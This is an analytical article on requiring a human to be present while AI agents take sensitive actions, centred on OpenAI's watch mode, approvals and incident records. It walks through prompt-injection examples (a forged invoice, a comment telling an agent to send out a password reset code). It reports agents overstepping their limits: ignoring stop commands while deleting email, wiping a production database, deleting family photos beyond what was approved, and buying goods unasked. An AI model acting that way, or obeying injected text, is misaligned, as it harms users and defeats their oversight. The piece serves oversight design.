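# Requiring a human or second party to be present when AI agents take sensitive actions

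## What a co-presence requirement is

A co-presence requirement is a rule that lets an AI agent take certain actions only while a particular person is watching and able to stop it. That person is usually the user who gave the agent its task, but can also be someone else, such as a supervisor or the other holder of a joint bank account. The best-documented example is in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report on an early browsing agent. The agent has a "watch mode" that pauses it on certain websites when the user goes idle or leaves the page.

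A co-presence requirement is a form of human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person approves, watches, interrupts or takes over an agent's work. It requires the person to be present while the action runs, so approving the action an hour earlier or reading a log the next morning doesn't satisfy it.

### How an agent works

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking steps in software, such as clicking, typing, sending messages, making payments or running code. Suppose a woman asks an agent to pay the household's electricity bill. The invoice is in her email and the money is in an account she shares with her partner. Unlike a chatbot that explains how to pay, the agent opens the email, finds the amount, fills in the payment form on the bank's site and submits it.

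It does this in a loop, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind Operator, divides into perception, reasoning and action. The model receives a screenshot, works out a next step from that screenshot and the earlier ones, and clicks, scrolls or types. It repeats this until it judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the same cycle from the programmer's side. The developer's program sends the task to the model, which returns a list of actions. The program runs them in order, captures the new screen and sends it back. The model only proposes actions, and ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, carries them out. The harness can block an action until some condition is met, such as a person being present. The preview version of OpenAI's tool returned one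 action at a time, but the current one can return a batch, which the harness runs before it takes another screenshot. A harness that checks for a person only between batches could therefore run several actions after that person has left the room.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the loop as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, the agent selects an action aₜ based on its goal g, a set of constraints c, an observation oₜ and an internal state hₜ, which it updates as it goes. For the electricity bill, g is "pay the bill" and c might include "no more than £200". The observation is always partial. A pop-up may cover half of the payee's name, or the page may change a second after the screenshot. The paper points out that a local mistake, which often stays text in a conversation, can become a deleted file or an unintended transfer in live software.

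### Which actions are sensitive

Most of an agent's actions don't need someone watching. An action is sensitive if its harm would be serious, hard to reverse, or suffered by someone other than the user. OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks and actions by similar criteria. In its example, buying the wrong pair of shoes is only annoying, but that was enough for OpenAI to require a safeguard for purchases. It placed stock trading at the high-risk end and barred Operator from it altogether.

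Severity and reversibility don't always go together. When OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks, it found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication, and a wrong item in a food order. The food order is trivial but can't be reversed once the food is cooked. The reminder takes seconds to correct, provided that someone notices before the missed dose. Because the sample is small and the model dates from January 2025, the range of errors is more useful than the rate, which is no guide to how often agents err today.

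The physical size of an action is also a poor guide to how sensitive it is, so a list of sensitive actions has to be based on their effects. Chen and colleagues class even a click as high-risk when it confirms a destructive operation. OpenAI advises developers to count typing private data into a web form as sending it, even if nobody has pressed "submit".

Companies also change the list. At its launch Operator refused banking transactions, so it would probably have refused to pay the electricity bill. OpenAI's later guide for developers allows financial transactions if the agent asks the user immediately beforehand. The same rule covers deleting data, changing account permissions and sending messages in the user's name.

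*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research, distinguishes the person who delegates a task from the people the task affects, because the latter may suffer the consequences without having authorized anything. The partner who shares the bank account is in that position, since half the money may be his and he has not asked the agent to do anything.

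### What the person is there to catch

OpenAI grouped Operator's risks by whether the model, the website or the user was at fault. A person's presence helps with each to a very different degree.

The simplest failure is a mistake by the agent, such as entering £1,430 for a £143 bill or choosing the wrong saved payee. A user who knows roughly what she owes has a fair chance of noticing the error and good reason to stop it.

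Prompt injection is text placed in a page, email or file that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Here it might be a line in a forged invoice telling any AI assistant that the supplier has changed its bank details. This works because the model receives the user's words and the invoice's words through the same channel. Zhu and Cai describe this as a collapse of the boundary between data and instructions, and add that an agent with credentials can then disclose data or change an account without authorization. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 injection scenarios. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no safeguards, in 47% with protective prompting alone and in 23% in its final form, though a manual review found only one of the remaining cases truly concerning. The system is nearly two years old, and OpenAI built the test from attacks that had fooled earlier versions. An injection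 is probably harder for the watcher to spot than the agent's own mistake, since the attacker wants the payment to look right and few people are likely to know their electricity supplier's account number.

The user's request may itself be harmful. Suppose the "bill" is really a transfer to the woman's private account, which she wants to make before her partner learns that she is leaving. Her presence protects nobody, even if she watches every click, because the agent is doing exactly what she asked. To stop the payment, either the model must refuse, as Operator did with 97% of the harmful agentic tasks in OpenAI's internal test, or a second party (someone other than the person who gave the agent its task) must be present.

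### The five elements of a rule

The instruction "keep a human in the loop" is vague because it doesn't specify where the human should be involved. Zhu and Cai list the possibilities: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring, stepping in, inspecting the result, and investigating afterwards. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong digit in a later step, while an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) uses broader categories, and co-presence falls under the one it calls real-time oversight, in which a person monitors and intervenes during the action.

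For software to enforce such a rule, someone has to write down five things:

1. the actions or places that trigger it;
2. who must be present;
3. what counts as present;
4. what that person can do;
5. what happens when presence lapses.

A complete rule for the electricity bill could require the user herself to be present on every page of the bank's site after login. She counts as present while the bank's page is her active tab and she has used the mouse or keyboard in the last thirty seconds. She can see each step, and she can stop the agent at once or take over the form. If she leaves or becomes inactive, the agent halts before its next action, keeps the form as it is, and continues when she returns.

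None of these settings is the obviously correct one, and changing any of them produces a different rule.

The trigger determines when the user must be present. If it covers only the final press of the "pay" button, she can leave while the agent fills in the form, but she misses the agent's edit to the saved payee. When she returns, she sees a familiar company name above an account number she has never memorized. If the trigger extends to her inbox, she is there when the forged invoice appears, but she has to sit through the whole task she wanted to hand over.

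Changing the person changes which failures the rule can catch. With the partner watching in her place, the secret transfer has a witness who has a reason to object. The cost is that the bill waits until he is free, and he may not know what she asked for. (A rule that both of them must approve the payment before it goes through is dual authorization, and neither of them would need to watch anything.)

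A system can define presence loosely or strictly. Without the thirty-second test, an open tab is enough, and she could be asleep beside the laptop. A touch on a security key is much better evidence that somebody is there, but only at that moment. Neither shows whether she is reading the screen. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, warn more generally that users watching an agent may grow complacent or distracted, as drivers do in cars that steer themselves but require hands on the wheel.

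Without a stop button, she is still present but can only watch the money leave. Zhu and Cai argue that a person needs to be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change the plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. They say that asking her after the agent has done something irreversible is "notification rather than control". Under the definition used here, a rule is a co-presence requirement only if it gives the person the power to stop the agent. A stop button doesn't give her that power if the agent finishes the form in half a second, before she can press it.

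The last element, what the agent does while she is away, matters if the bill is due at midnight. Pausing is the cautious default, but the bank may log her out in the meantime and the supplier may charge a late fee. Cancelling and clearing the form is safer if other people use the laptop. A less drastic setting holds the payment and lets the agent continue unrelated work, such as filing the gas bill. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that organizations do something similar by tracing which planned actions depend on the held one, suspending only those, and checking them against current data before they run. The paper's reasoning is that oversight which blocks everything gives an organization a motive to reduce that oversight. A step may also be under way when she leaves. For any interruption, Feng and colleagues ask whether the agent should abort at once or finish the current step, and how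 it should undo what it has just done.

### Names for the idea

The field has no settled term for this kind of requirement. "Co-presence requirement" is a descriptive label, and the closest existing terms each mean something slightly different.

Watch mode is OpenAI's product name, and the person present is always the user. Feng and colleagues, who examined 22 agent systems, use the name for a general design pattern that also protects privacy. They say that an agent in watch mode takes in less information, and that Operator stops taking screenshots. The passage on watch mode in OpenAI's system card describes only the pause when the user is inactive or elsewhere, with no mention of screenshots.

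The term "attended automation" comes from robotic process automation, the older practice of scripting repetitive office work. An attended bot runs on an employee's computer while the employee is working there, and an unattended bot runs on its own. The term doesn't necessarily mean that the bot stops when the employee leaves.

The two-person rule is a security practice best known from the handling of nuclear weapons. It forbids anyone to be alone with the critical equipment, so that each of two authorized people can detect a wrong act by the other. The rule closely resembles a co-presence requirement with a second party, except that it was developed for two humans, with no software agent involved.

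"Human present" is the misleading term. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's specification for securing payments that agents make, uses it to mean that the user sees the final checkout and explicitly approves it, even if she watched none of the shopping. In the opposite mode, "human not present", she approves a set of limits in advance and, in AP2's example, leaves the session. The woman who comes back from the kitchen for the last screen of her electricity payment would be present in AP2's sense, but under the rule above the agent should have stopped, because she was absent for most of the payment.

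The argument for some such check on AI agents goes back at least to 2023, when Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed that users authorize actions too important to get wrong even occasionally, such as a large irreversible payment. In their OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, they recognized that people who approve many things approve them quickly, but left open how to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". Another of their suggestions is closer to a presence rule. Whoever deploys an agent can make it time out periodically until a human reviews and reauthorizes it, so that it doesn't run unsupervised for longer than intended.

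## How presence differs from approval, takeover and later review

The woman with the electricity bill could keep control of the payment by approving or rejecting it before the agent pays, watching the agent work, interrupting when something looks odd, filling in the last form herself, or checking her bank statement the next day. Each option gives her different information at a different time, so each lets her catch different mistakes.

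| Form of oversight | When she acts | What she sees | What she can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the action runs | The agent's proposal | A wrong amount or payee, if the proposal shows it |
| Presence | While the action runs | The live screen, step by step | Errors that show on the screen and unfold slowly enough to stop |
| Interruption | Whenever she chooses to step in | Whatever she happens to be looking at | Errors she notices, and none while she is away |
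| Takeover | At the sensitive step, which she performs | The page as the agent left it | Mistakes in that step, and earlier ones still visible on the page |
| Later review | After the action has taken effect | The log, the result and the whole sequence | Patterns that no single step reveals, though she can only repair the damage |

Approval and presence differ most when the user does nothing. An agent that needs approval for a payment (OpenAI calls this a confirmation) won't pay until the user answers, so a lapse of attention only delays the payment. Under a presence rule, the agent continues as long as the user seems to be there, so the payment goes through even if the user isn't paying attention.

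Approval gives her a narrower view. She judges the agent's account of what it is about to do, which may not reveal an earlier change to the saved payee. Zhu and Cai warn that an approval prompt can come after the meaningful decision. The agent also has to recognise that it should ask, an ability OpenAI scores in its tests. A presence rule that covers every page of the bank's site doesn't rely on the agent's judgment about when to ask.

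An agent can have a stop button without anyone being required to be near it, so the ability to interrupt is different from presence. The two are easy to confuse because a watcher stops the agent by interrupting it. Many experienced users seem to work with a stop button but no requirement to be present. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, on the same study, puts the share above 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in roughly 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. These percentages don't measure how many errors users missed while looking elsewhere.

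Takeover prevents the agent from mistyping a password, because the user types it instead. But she types it into whatever page the agent has reached, and if that page is a convincing copy of her bank's site, she will give her password away.

### Levels of autonomy

A popular way to classify agents is by how much they involve the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

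1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel, and the user can take control of the agent's work at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it can't proceed alone, for example because it lacks a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
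5. Observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs and has an emergency off-switch, but no other control.

(The operator at level 1 is a person. The authors place OpenAI's product of the same name at level 2.)

Presence isn't one of these levels, and none of them guarantees it. A collaborator may be too busy with her own half of the work to watch the agent do the other half, while an observer may watch the log all day. The level determines what each can do about a wrong payment. The collaborator can take over the form, but the observer can only shut the whole agent down. A developer could therefore run an agent at level 4 for most of a task and require the user to watch it on the bank's site, provided that she also gets a usable way to stop it there.

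*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. It traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. Zhu and Cai are wary of ranking agents on a single scale because it hides what matters most for risk, such as what an agent has permission to change and whether anyone can reverse the effects.

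The incident record gives their objection some support. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure and finds all 12 at both low and high autonomy. It argues that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form a failure takes, not whether one occurs. I would be cautious about drawing that conclusion from the counts alone, because about 65% of the incidents involved low autonomy and the researchers derived their categories from the same incidents. They also group users who approve a plan in advance with those who see only a summary afterwards, coding both as high autonomy. These users have very different chances of preventing harm, which is a good reason to look beyond the autonomy level to what a person can do before a particular action takes effect.

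### The four premises behind watching

The argument for presence sounds obvious: if somebody is watching, somebody can stop the agent. It actually depends on four premises:

1. The person sees the action.
2. She recognises it as wrong.
3. She does so before it takes effect.
4. She can stop it.

If all four premises hold and she wants to stop the action, it won't take effect. (In the secret transfer to the woman's own account, the watcher doesn't want to stop it.) If any premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows. She can't judge an action she doesn't see, and she has no reason to intervene if she sees it but thinks it's fine. If she realises too late, or presses a button that doesn't work, the harm happens even though she is present.

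The same argument can be written as a probability:

P(stopped) = P(sees) × P(recognises | sees) × P(in time | recognises) × P(can stop | in time)

Each term is the chance that one premise holds, given that the earlier ones do. If each were 90%, to take an illustrative figure, the watcher would stop 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of wrong actions and let through about a third, despite being good at every part of the job. If any term is zero, the product is zero, so a clearer screen doesn't help when the stop button is broken.

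Four of Wang and colleagues' categories match the premises fairly closely. In 38 incidents, users couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. In 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real opportunity to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. In 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed. One incident can fall into several categories, and public reports are a poor guide to how often failures happen in ordinary use, so these numbers can't supply the formula's values. They do show that all four kinds of failure occur in deployed products.

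Two of the incidents help to separate the premises. An agent from Lovable, a company whose product builds websites, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so that it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw. Someone could have watched every line appear and still missed it, because seeing code and recognising a mistake in it are separate skills. (How well people manage either while watching an agent is a question for experiments on attention.)

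In the other incident, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin to mass-delete her Gmail inbox. She knew it was wrong and repeatedly told the agent to stop while the deletion was under way. It continued until she reached her computer and terminated the process, by which time it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Her attention couldn't prevent this loss because the fourth premise was false.

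### How much time the watcher needs

The third premise is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent drafts an email and sends it 1.5 seconds after the draft appears. The user needs 4 seconds to read the draft, notice the wrong recipient and press stop, so she presses it 2.5 seconds after the email has gone. She was present and attentive and had a working stop button, but watching couldn't have prevented the mistake.

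Now suppose the mail service holds each message for 5 seconds after the agent presses send. The email will leave 6.5 seconds after the draft appears, so her stop at 4 seconds prevents it with 2.5 seconds to spare. In general, let w be the time between an action's appearance and its effect, r the time a person needs to notice, judge and stop it, and h the length of the hold. Watching can work only if:

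r < w + h

In this example, any hold longer than 2.5 seconds is enough. A five-second hold gives her some margin, but if she glances at her phone and notices the draft three seconds late, she needs 7 seconds in total, and the email has already been sent.

The value of r also depends on the mistake. A wrong name at the top of an email takes a moment to spot, while a wrong figure in an attached contract could take ten minutes, and few people would accept a ten-minute hold on every message. Approval suits the contract better because the reviewer has no deadline. The time a stop command takes to reach the agent is also part of r, and it grows if the software checks for the command only between batches.

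A case in Wang and colleagues' collection shows why a fixed reaction time can mislead. A coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with every volume-level backup, in roughly nine seconds. The agent was using an access token that the company had issued for managing domain names, and nothing indicated that it could also delete production data. A watcher would have had to work that out before she had any reason to press stop, so a four-second reaction time might not have been enough.

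### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent clicks "Delete account" when the user asked for "Deactivate". If the click takes effect immediately and permanently, w is close to zero. A person watching may see the mistake and understand it at once, but only after the account is gone. Approval before the click solves this problem, as long as the prompt identifies the button and its effect. A hold also solves it, if the site offers one. Chen and colleagues point out that even a short delay between checking the screen and acting can cause a failure, because the page may change in the meantime. One of OpenAI's code samples therefore checks the control's position again just before clicking, which is a small example of binding an approval to the action it was for.

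A less drastic version happened to a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. According to Wang and colleagues, it bought a dozen for about $31 instead of reporting the options. The only mistake was placing the order, so asking him first would have let him say that he only wanted prices.

Data leaked in small steps is harder to catch. An agent working through a customer's file might read a malicious web page, then enter the customer's postcode in a delivery calculator, her date of birth in an age check and her surname in a search box, all on sites that belong to the same attacker. The user sees every step and has plenty of time and a working stop button. The second premise fails because no individual step looks wrong. Asking the user to approve each step wouldn't help much, since they would be judging the same harmless-looking entries.

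Zhu and Cai describe the general problem as one of composition, in which actions that are each permitted can add up to an outcome that isn't. Someone reviewing the log later can see this more easily because she has the three entries together, but she can't get the data back. Controls that apply to the actions as a whole are more promising. A harness could track which fields from a customer's file have gone to outside sites and block the next one, or ask a person once before any of the file leaves. In a different case, a request phrased as routine administration induced a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. Wang and colleagues found no approval checkpoint between the request and the export. A prompt showing the number 45,000 might have made someone hesitate, though an employee who thought the request was routine could still have approved it.

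In the third case, the user gave approval but couldn't see what the agent then did. In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked for permission to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files" and he agreed. It then deleted a folder containing about 15 years of family photos. Wang and colleagues classify the incident as limited visibility, because the user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until the folder had disappeared.

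The public evidence is mostly Davidov's own account, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* treats the deletion as an allegation. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent says its script ran a delete command on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. The agent's explanation doesn't prove the cause, but it fits Davidov's description of a reorganisation that went wrong.

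If these accounts are right, his approval covered temporary Office files, not the command that did the damage. Being at the computer couldn't make up for that, since the first premise was false. Even if he had seen the command, he might have learned little from it. He would have needed to know that the folder was full while the agent was treating it as empty, and to stop the command before it ran. A better approval request would have listed the folder, the number of files in it and whether they would go to the Trash.

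NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that deleting the photos through the terminal bypassed the Trash, and that Time Machine and standard disk recovery both failed. Davidov got the photos back because Apple's support staff directed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. He discovered the loss afterwards and a copy happened to exist; neither his approval nor his presence saved the photos.

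### What code execution does to watching

In most of the examples so far, an agent clicks and types step by step. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's developer guide instead recommends code execution for its model GPT-6 Astra. The model writes a script that operates the browser or desktop, and the developer's software runs it. According to the guide, one call can combine actions, loops or conditional logic. In June, OpenAI had presented code execution as one of three common set-ups. Developers can still choose to have the model return individual clicks and keystrokes.

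Suppose an agent has 40 invoices to pay. If it works by clicking, it might fill in a form, submit it, look at the new screen and decide its next step, so the watcher sees 40 fairly distinct payments to judge. If it writes a loop, all 40 can go through in one call. If each payment takes half a second, the job takes 20 seconds, and a watcher who needs 4 seconds to spot a wrong payee and stop the script will be too late for that payment and the seven after it.

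The person watching may not see the payments being made if the interface shows only screenshots and the software takes the next one only after the whole batch is finished. She would see the screen as it was before the batch and as it was afterward.

Code execution changes what a person approves. In OpenAI's sample code for connecting a model to a computer, the program prints the entire script and asks the user to type "yes" before running it. That one answer covers everything in the script. Someone who wanted to check 40 payments in advance would have to read a program, and even after reading it carefully might not know what it will do. For example, the script might add the payee on the invoice whenever it finds no saved payee. It could pay 39 invoices to saved payees and then send money to a fraudster on the last.

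Chen and colleagues observe that code and other high-level commands often improve efficiency and logging, although each mistake can have larger consequences. A programmer may find one page of code much easier to inspect than several hundred clicks, and the script gives a later reviewer an exact record of the agent's instructions. The script is much less useful to someone paying her household bills.

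Developers can restore some of the lost stopping points by putting a control inside the sensitive operation. OpenAI advises them to apply permissions in the functions the model uses, and to give the environment that runs the model's scripts a way to pause for a person's input. For example, the harness could provide a payment function that shows the payee and amount and waits. Every payment made through that function would then stop, however the model writes its loop. To avoid 40 nearly identical prompts, the function could wait only when the payee is new or the amount is unusual. This works only if the script has no other way to make the payment. If it can click the bank's "pay" button directly, it can bypass the function even if nobody intended that.

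Some designs let an agent operate without anyone watching the screen. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can use applications on a locked Mac. According to OpenAI's documentation, it covers every display while it works and relocks the computer if it detects someone using the keyboard or pointer. Moving the mouse might keep an agent running under a presence rule, but here it locks the computer, because the designers wanted to protect an unattended machine from anyone who walks up to it.

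### Choosing between approval and presence

Approval is the better check when the harm would come from one step and a person can judge that step from a few facts. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders often meet both conditions. Approval is especially useful when the step is instant or irreversible, because the agent can't act until the person answers. The approval prompt must include the facts most likely to be wrong. For a payment, it must show the account number and whether it has changed, as well as the company name.

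Presence makes more sense than approval when something could go wrong at many points and nobody can work out in advance what to ask the person to approve. An agent bargaining with a seller over a used car makes dozens of small decisions about what to reveal and when to raise its offer. Approving each sentence would take about as much effort as writing it, while approving only the final price would come too late to stop the agent from disclosing the buyer's limit. Watching can help if the messages appear slowly enough, the buyer understands them, and a delay before sending gives her time to stop one.

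Some tasks need both presence and approval. Paying the electricity bill is one, because the agent could alter the saved payee several pages before it pays. The user should be present while the agent works on the bank's site, so that she has a chance to see the change, and should also approve the final payment, because she might not be quick enough to stop it. In OpenAI's booking demonstration for developers, the user can similarly watch the browser, take control, return it or stop the run, and the agent still asks for approval before it submits the reservation. The demonstration doesn't require the user to watch, so a developer who wanted a co-presence requirement would have to add a rule that pauses the agent when the user leaves.

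Neither check is enough when the steps are too fast or too obscure for a person to judge, or harmful only in combination. The service operator then has to limit what the agent can access and make its actions reversible. Wang and colleagues stress that undo has to be part of the design, since an operation can be reversed only if it preserves what is needed to reverse it. For a job like tidying the desktop, the operator could let the agent move files into a holding folder but not delete them. The couple could then look through the folder before emptying it.

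## Watch mode and other products that require the user to watch

OpenAI launched watch mode with Operator in January 2025 and kept it in two later products, ChatGPT agent and the Atlas browser. It has since withdrawn all three. Its guides to the products that replaced them describe approvals, takeovers and site permissions, but don't mention watch mode. In the roughly eighteen months that watch mode was in use, OpenAI changed several of its settings but published very little about whether it worked.

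### How watch mode works

OpenAI's system card for Operator ties watch mode to places. On some websites a mistake can do more damage than elsewhere, and the card's example is an email service, where the agent might share sensitive information by accident. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), adds financial services. Together the two documents describe a process with five steps:

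1. The agent arrives at a site that OpenAI treats as sensitive.
2. Operator warns the user that she has to supervise.
3. The agent works while she stays active on the page.
4. If she becomes inactive or navigates away, the software pauses the agent automatically.
5. When she comes back, she can resume the task.

The card doesn't specify how long a user can go without touching the mouse before she counts as inactive, how Operator recognises a sensitive site, or what happens to a click already under way. A developer copying the rule would need these details. The last step seems to leave the restart to the user, which would give her a chance to look at the screen before the agent acts again.

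OpenAI had trained Operator to refuse banking transactions, but it still needed watch mode on financial sites because it didn't always refuse. On a set of artificial test cases, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse. A user might also ask for something at her bank that isn't a transaction, such as finding an old statement, and the agent would then be logged in to her account.

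Watch mode was also hard to use with another feature. OpenAI advertised that users could run several tasks at once in separate conversations, such as ordering an enamel mug on Etsy while booking a campsite. That works well when the user doesn't have to watch either task. But a user with one agent in her email and another on her bank's site could be on only one page at a time, and the other agent would presumably pause.

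### From Operator to Atlas

ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator in July 2025, changed how long the user had to watch. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode came on when the agent's browser entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on until the end of the run.

An example in OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* suggests why this matters, although OpenAI doesn't use it for that purpose. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking her calendar and recent emails. While researching restaurants, the agent reads a malicious comment that tells it to fetch a password reset code from her Gmail account and send it to the attacker's website. If watch mode applied only on Gmail, the user could leave as soon as the agent moved on to the restaurants. She could also be away when it typed the code into the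 attacker's site. Under the longer rule, once her email is open in the browser, she has to stay through all of these steps.

The user would still have to notice the code leaving, but the model alone was not a reliable defence. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of prompt injections that required it to fetch the sensitive data itself, compared with 75% for the version of Operator based on o3. These figures are for the models alone, without the monitors, confirmations and other safeguards around them.

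The longer rule had a gap because, in the system card, watch mode applies only to the visual browser. ChatGPT agent could also run code in a terminal and read data through connectors, which link it directly to services such as Google Drive. Reading the same emails through a connector would apparently not have triggered watch mode, even though the attacker's instructions and the reset code would have been just as dangerous. OpenAI did restrict what the terminal could send and receive, and it switched off ChatGPT's memory to keep an injection from extracting data stored there.

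Operator paused when the user left the page, whereas ChatGPT agent paused when the user left the conversation in ChatGPT. This pause could interfere with scheduled tasks, which users could set to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. If a task opened a user's email in the browser at 7 a.m., watch mode would presumably have paused it until the user opened the conversation.

Away from sensitive sites, the agent did not always have to wait for the user. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of agents, records that the agent could ask the user for feedback and, in some cases, continue if she didn't answer. If she walked away, the agent might therefore stop at her inbox but choose a hotel after asking which she preferred and getting no reply.

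OpenAI also expanded the list of risks that watch mode is meant to address. In the May 2025 system card for the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI (2025) presented it as a defence against prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes. In the July card, OpenAI added harmful requests by the user. This addition is harder to justify, because the person watching is the one who made the request. Watch mode might slow down a fraudster who wants to run hundreds of accounts at once, since he can't watch them all, but OpenAI doesn't make this argument in the card.

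Atlas, a web browser OpenAI released in October 2025, had a built-in agent that could use sites where the user was already signed in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) said that the agent would pause "to ensure you're watching" on specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, soon gave more detail in a Twitter post, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey wrote that Atlas would alert the user that the site was sensitive and require her to keep its tab active, pausing the agent if she moved to another tab.

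An active tab is weak evidence that anyone is looking at it, but it does show the user the page the agent is working on. Requiring the user to have the right ChatGPT conversation open was a looser condition, because they might be reading the agent's messages while it worked in a window they hadn't opened.

Atlas also offered a "logged out mode", in which the agent worked without access to the user's accounts. This meant it couldn't, for example, send money from the user's bank account, even if the user wasn't paying attention. Stuckey recommended this mode for any task that didn't need the accounts. He thought the logged-in mode was best suited to narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, and warned against requests like reviewing all of one's emails and doing whatever they call for.

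### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI published far more evidence about confirmations than about watch mode. OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes like Operator's 13 errors on 100 everyday prompts by about 90%. It also ran the finished model on 607 tasks in 20 risky categories and measured its recall:

recall = actions for which the agent asked first ÷ actions for which it should have asked first

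Average recall was 92%, so the agent went ahead without asking in about one in twelve of the cases where it should have asked. Recall doesn't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be useless. The card has no figure for how often Operator asked unnecessarily.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret, because a confirmation prevents a mistake only if the user notices the mistake and says no. If the 92% recall also applied to the errors in the 100-prompt test, users would have to catch about 98% (0.90 ÷ 0.92) of the errors the agent asked them about to reduce the risk by 90%. That is a lot to expect during a routine task such as ordering groceries. OpenAI doesn't explain the calculation, but it may have counted every error as harmless once the agent had asked about it.

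Later models had similar recall. OpenAI reported 94% for o3 Operator in May 2025 and 91.0% for ChatGPT agent in July, which looks like a small step backwards. But the July card also gives new results for the two older models, both lower than before:

| Agent | Recall in its own system card | Recall in the July 2025 card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, original model | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator, o3 model | 94% | 92.1% |
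| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

In the July figures, ChatGPT agent's score falls between those of the two versions of Operator, and the three scores span just over one percentage point. OpenAI says the 91.0% figure is an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

ChatGPT agent did better on the actions that matter most. It asked first in 100% of the test cases that involved completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, and in 99.9% of those that involved high-stakes messages. o3 Operator had also asked before every financial transaction in its test. The July card doesn't include the number of cases used to calculate these percentages. The evidence on accidental sharing of private data was a manual check of only eight tasks, all of which the agent passed.

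Neither Operator card reports a test of watch mode itself, nor does the part of the ChatGPT agent card that presents it as a safeguard. The closest is a remark in the first Operator card that watch mode covers the one prompt injection scenario OpenAI still considered truly concerning. The user would therefore have had to be present, but the card doesn't show whether they would have spotted the attack.

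By contrast, OpenAI published numbers for another safeguard that pauses the agent, a monitor that looks for prompt injections on the screen. The monitor caught 99% of 77 injection attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. OpenAI could have measured watch mode similarly, by counting how often it came on at bank or email sites, how often it came on where it wasn't needed, and how many actions the agent completed after the user left. OpenAI would need a separate experiment to measure how many mistakes users stopped while they were there.

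The missing figures matter because OpenAI relied on watch mode when other safeguards failed. The July card lists it among the protections for cases in which the agent "fails to get user confirmation when it should". When the agent didn't ask, a user who was watching might have been the last person able to stop it. ChatGPT agent was also supposed to refuse transfers between financial accounts. In OpenAI's test of such high-stakes tasks, it refused 89%, down from 98% for o3 Operator. If it accepted a transfer on a bank's website, watch mode should at least have kept the account holder at the screen.

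### Willison's trial

Watch mode did not seem to come on in a small outside trial. On 22 October 2025, the day after Atlas launched, Willison ran the agent on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and on an online banking site. On both sites, the agent kept navigating after he switched to another application.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI hadn't marked those sites as sensitive. Omitting GitHub is understandable if the company was thinking mainly of money and email, although a wrong click there could delete a project or expose a password. Omitting the bank is more surprising, since financial institutions were OpenAI's example. But the announcement said "specific sensitive sites", and such a list can easily leave out a particular bank.

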